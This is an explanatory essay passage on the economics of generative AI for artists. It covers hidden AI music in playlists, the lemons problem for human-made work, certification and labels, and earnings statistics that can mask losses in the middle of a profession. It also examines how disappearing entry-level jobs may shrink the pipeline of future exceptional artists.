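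Listeners are in a similar position. In a survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, according to Deezer's own data, 57% of people have some. If both figures describe the same listeners, at least 31% of them were wrong. In the same survey, 80% of people wanted labels on all AI music, but agreeing with a survey question takes as little effort as sending in a coupon for cinema orchestras did.

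When buyers can't check who made something, honest sellers lose money. Economists call this a "lemons" problem, after the American word for a bad used car, and *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* applies it to art. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a drawing by a person and $20 for one by a machine, and knows that 30% of the drawings sold as handmade are fakes. She will pay only $76, the average value. An artist who needs $80 to cover her time stops selling, which raises the proportion of fakes. Once half are fakes, buyers pay only $60, and more artists leave.

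McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers who want human work to rely first on personal contact, by commissioning work directly or buying from people they know, and later on certificates. Platforms can also help buyers avoid AI work. Bandcamp, an online music shop, banned AI music in January 2026, and Deezer planned to let users filter it out of searches by the end of the year. Labels seem compatible with a healthy market, since total sales rose on the stock-image site where they were compulsory. But they didn't save the jobs of sellers who refused to use AI, because many buyers of stock images had no reason to prefer human ones.

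Live singers and piano teachers don't need a certificate to show that their work is human, because their audiences and pupils can see them. Among people who sell copies of their work, those who are already famous can prove this most easily. A well-known novelist has given readings, met her readers and published books before AI could write one. An unknown novelist with the same ability can't easily prove that she wrote her own book. If proof is expensive or unreliable, the premium for human work could therefore go mostly to established names.

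McGurk and Khachaturov warn that the market for certified human work may pay well but employ few people, and that it may depend on wealthy buyers.

### Why average pay can hide the damage

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) uses national statistics to compare American artistic occupations by how much language models could do or assist with their tasks. It finds little sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations through 2023, and some estimates show a small rise. Employment in these occupations may have grown more slowly in 2023, but that result depends on the method.

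Exposure was more clearly associated with hours than with earnings, possibly because artists now spend more time on drafts and revisions without being paid more for them. If an artist still earns $40,000 a year but works 2,200 hours instead of 2,000, her hourly pay falls from $20 to about $18.

This is useful evidence that ChatGPT did not immediately ruin artists' incomes. But the earnings data stop in 2023, before AI could make convincing songs and videos. The exposure measure is also based on language models, so it may miss much of the effect of image generators.

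An average can also stay the same while people in the middle lose out. Here is an invented profession of 100 illustrators, 10 of them stars, 60 in the middle and 30 beginners:

| | Each star earns | Each in the middle earns | Each beginner earns | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $56,000 | $50,000 |
| Stars take work from the middle | $260,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $56,000 | $40,000 |
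| Half of the middle leave | $200,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $58,600 | $50,000 |

In the second row, the typical illustrator loses a fifth of her income and the mean doesn't change. In the third, 30 people lose their careers and the mean rises, because the data exclude anyone who has left the profession. Even the median doesn't show this loss. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

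The freelance studies and Makridis's results may therefore both be right. Clients can stop commissioning small jobs well before employers cut staff artists' salaries, and an illustrator who loses a few commissions may make up the income by teaching.

### Where would the next stars learn?

Some AI executives predict that AI will replace average workers but not the best. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of AI replacing the "median human" in most fields. The sociologists Petre and Ticona reply in *The Starving Artist vs. A.I* that great artists usually start out as average ones. A median writer in her twenties may become a great one by her forties if she can make a living from writing in between.

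They give the example of Karla Ortiz, an illustrator and concept artist from a lower-middle-class family in Puerto Rico, who supported herself early on by colouring comics and making art for video game companies. She says she could not have made a living as an artist without such jobs, and that many people can't find them today because employers use AI instead. The jobs also gave her practice and industry contacts.

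Losing these entry-level jobs could make top talent scarcer, but only after a long delay. For example, the jobs might let 1,000 illustrators a year keep working long enough to get really good, and 10 of them might become exceptional. If AI removed half of the jobs and nothing replaced them, there would be about five exceptional newcomers a year, and buyers would eventually have to compete harder for them. Today's stars would face fewer rivals and could earn more. Talent would also be harder to discover, because a comics publisher that no longer hires colourists has one less way to find out who is good.

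The young artists who remain would probably come from richer families, since they could afford to practise without pay. Unpaid internships already favour such people. Who gets the chance to become a star would then depend more on parents' money and less on ability.

The loss may be smaller than this example suggests. AI also makes some kinds of practice cheaper, because a young director can now try out a scene that would once have needed a crew. Some entry-level jobs don't teach much. Five years of removing backgrounds from product photographs may teach someone less than five years of drawing in the evenings. And a beginner who can't get hired by a studio can still publish her own work, though she then has to compete for an audience with everyone else doing the same.

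It is too early to measure the effect on exceptional artists, since people who would have started their first jobs in 2023 are still in their twenties. The earliest evidence will probably come from hiring. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* and found that AI had reduced job opportunities and added stress. Most of these artists strongly opposed using AI, which may have influenced their answers. Companies may also cut training jobs before AI can do them well. Petre and Ticona note that organisations tend to copy one another when they don't understand a new technology, so a studio might stop hiring assistants mainly because its competitors have.
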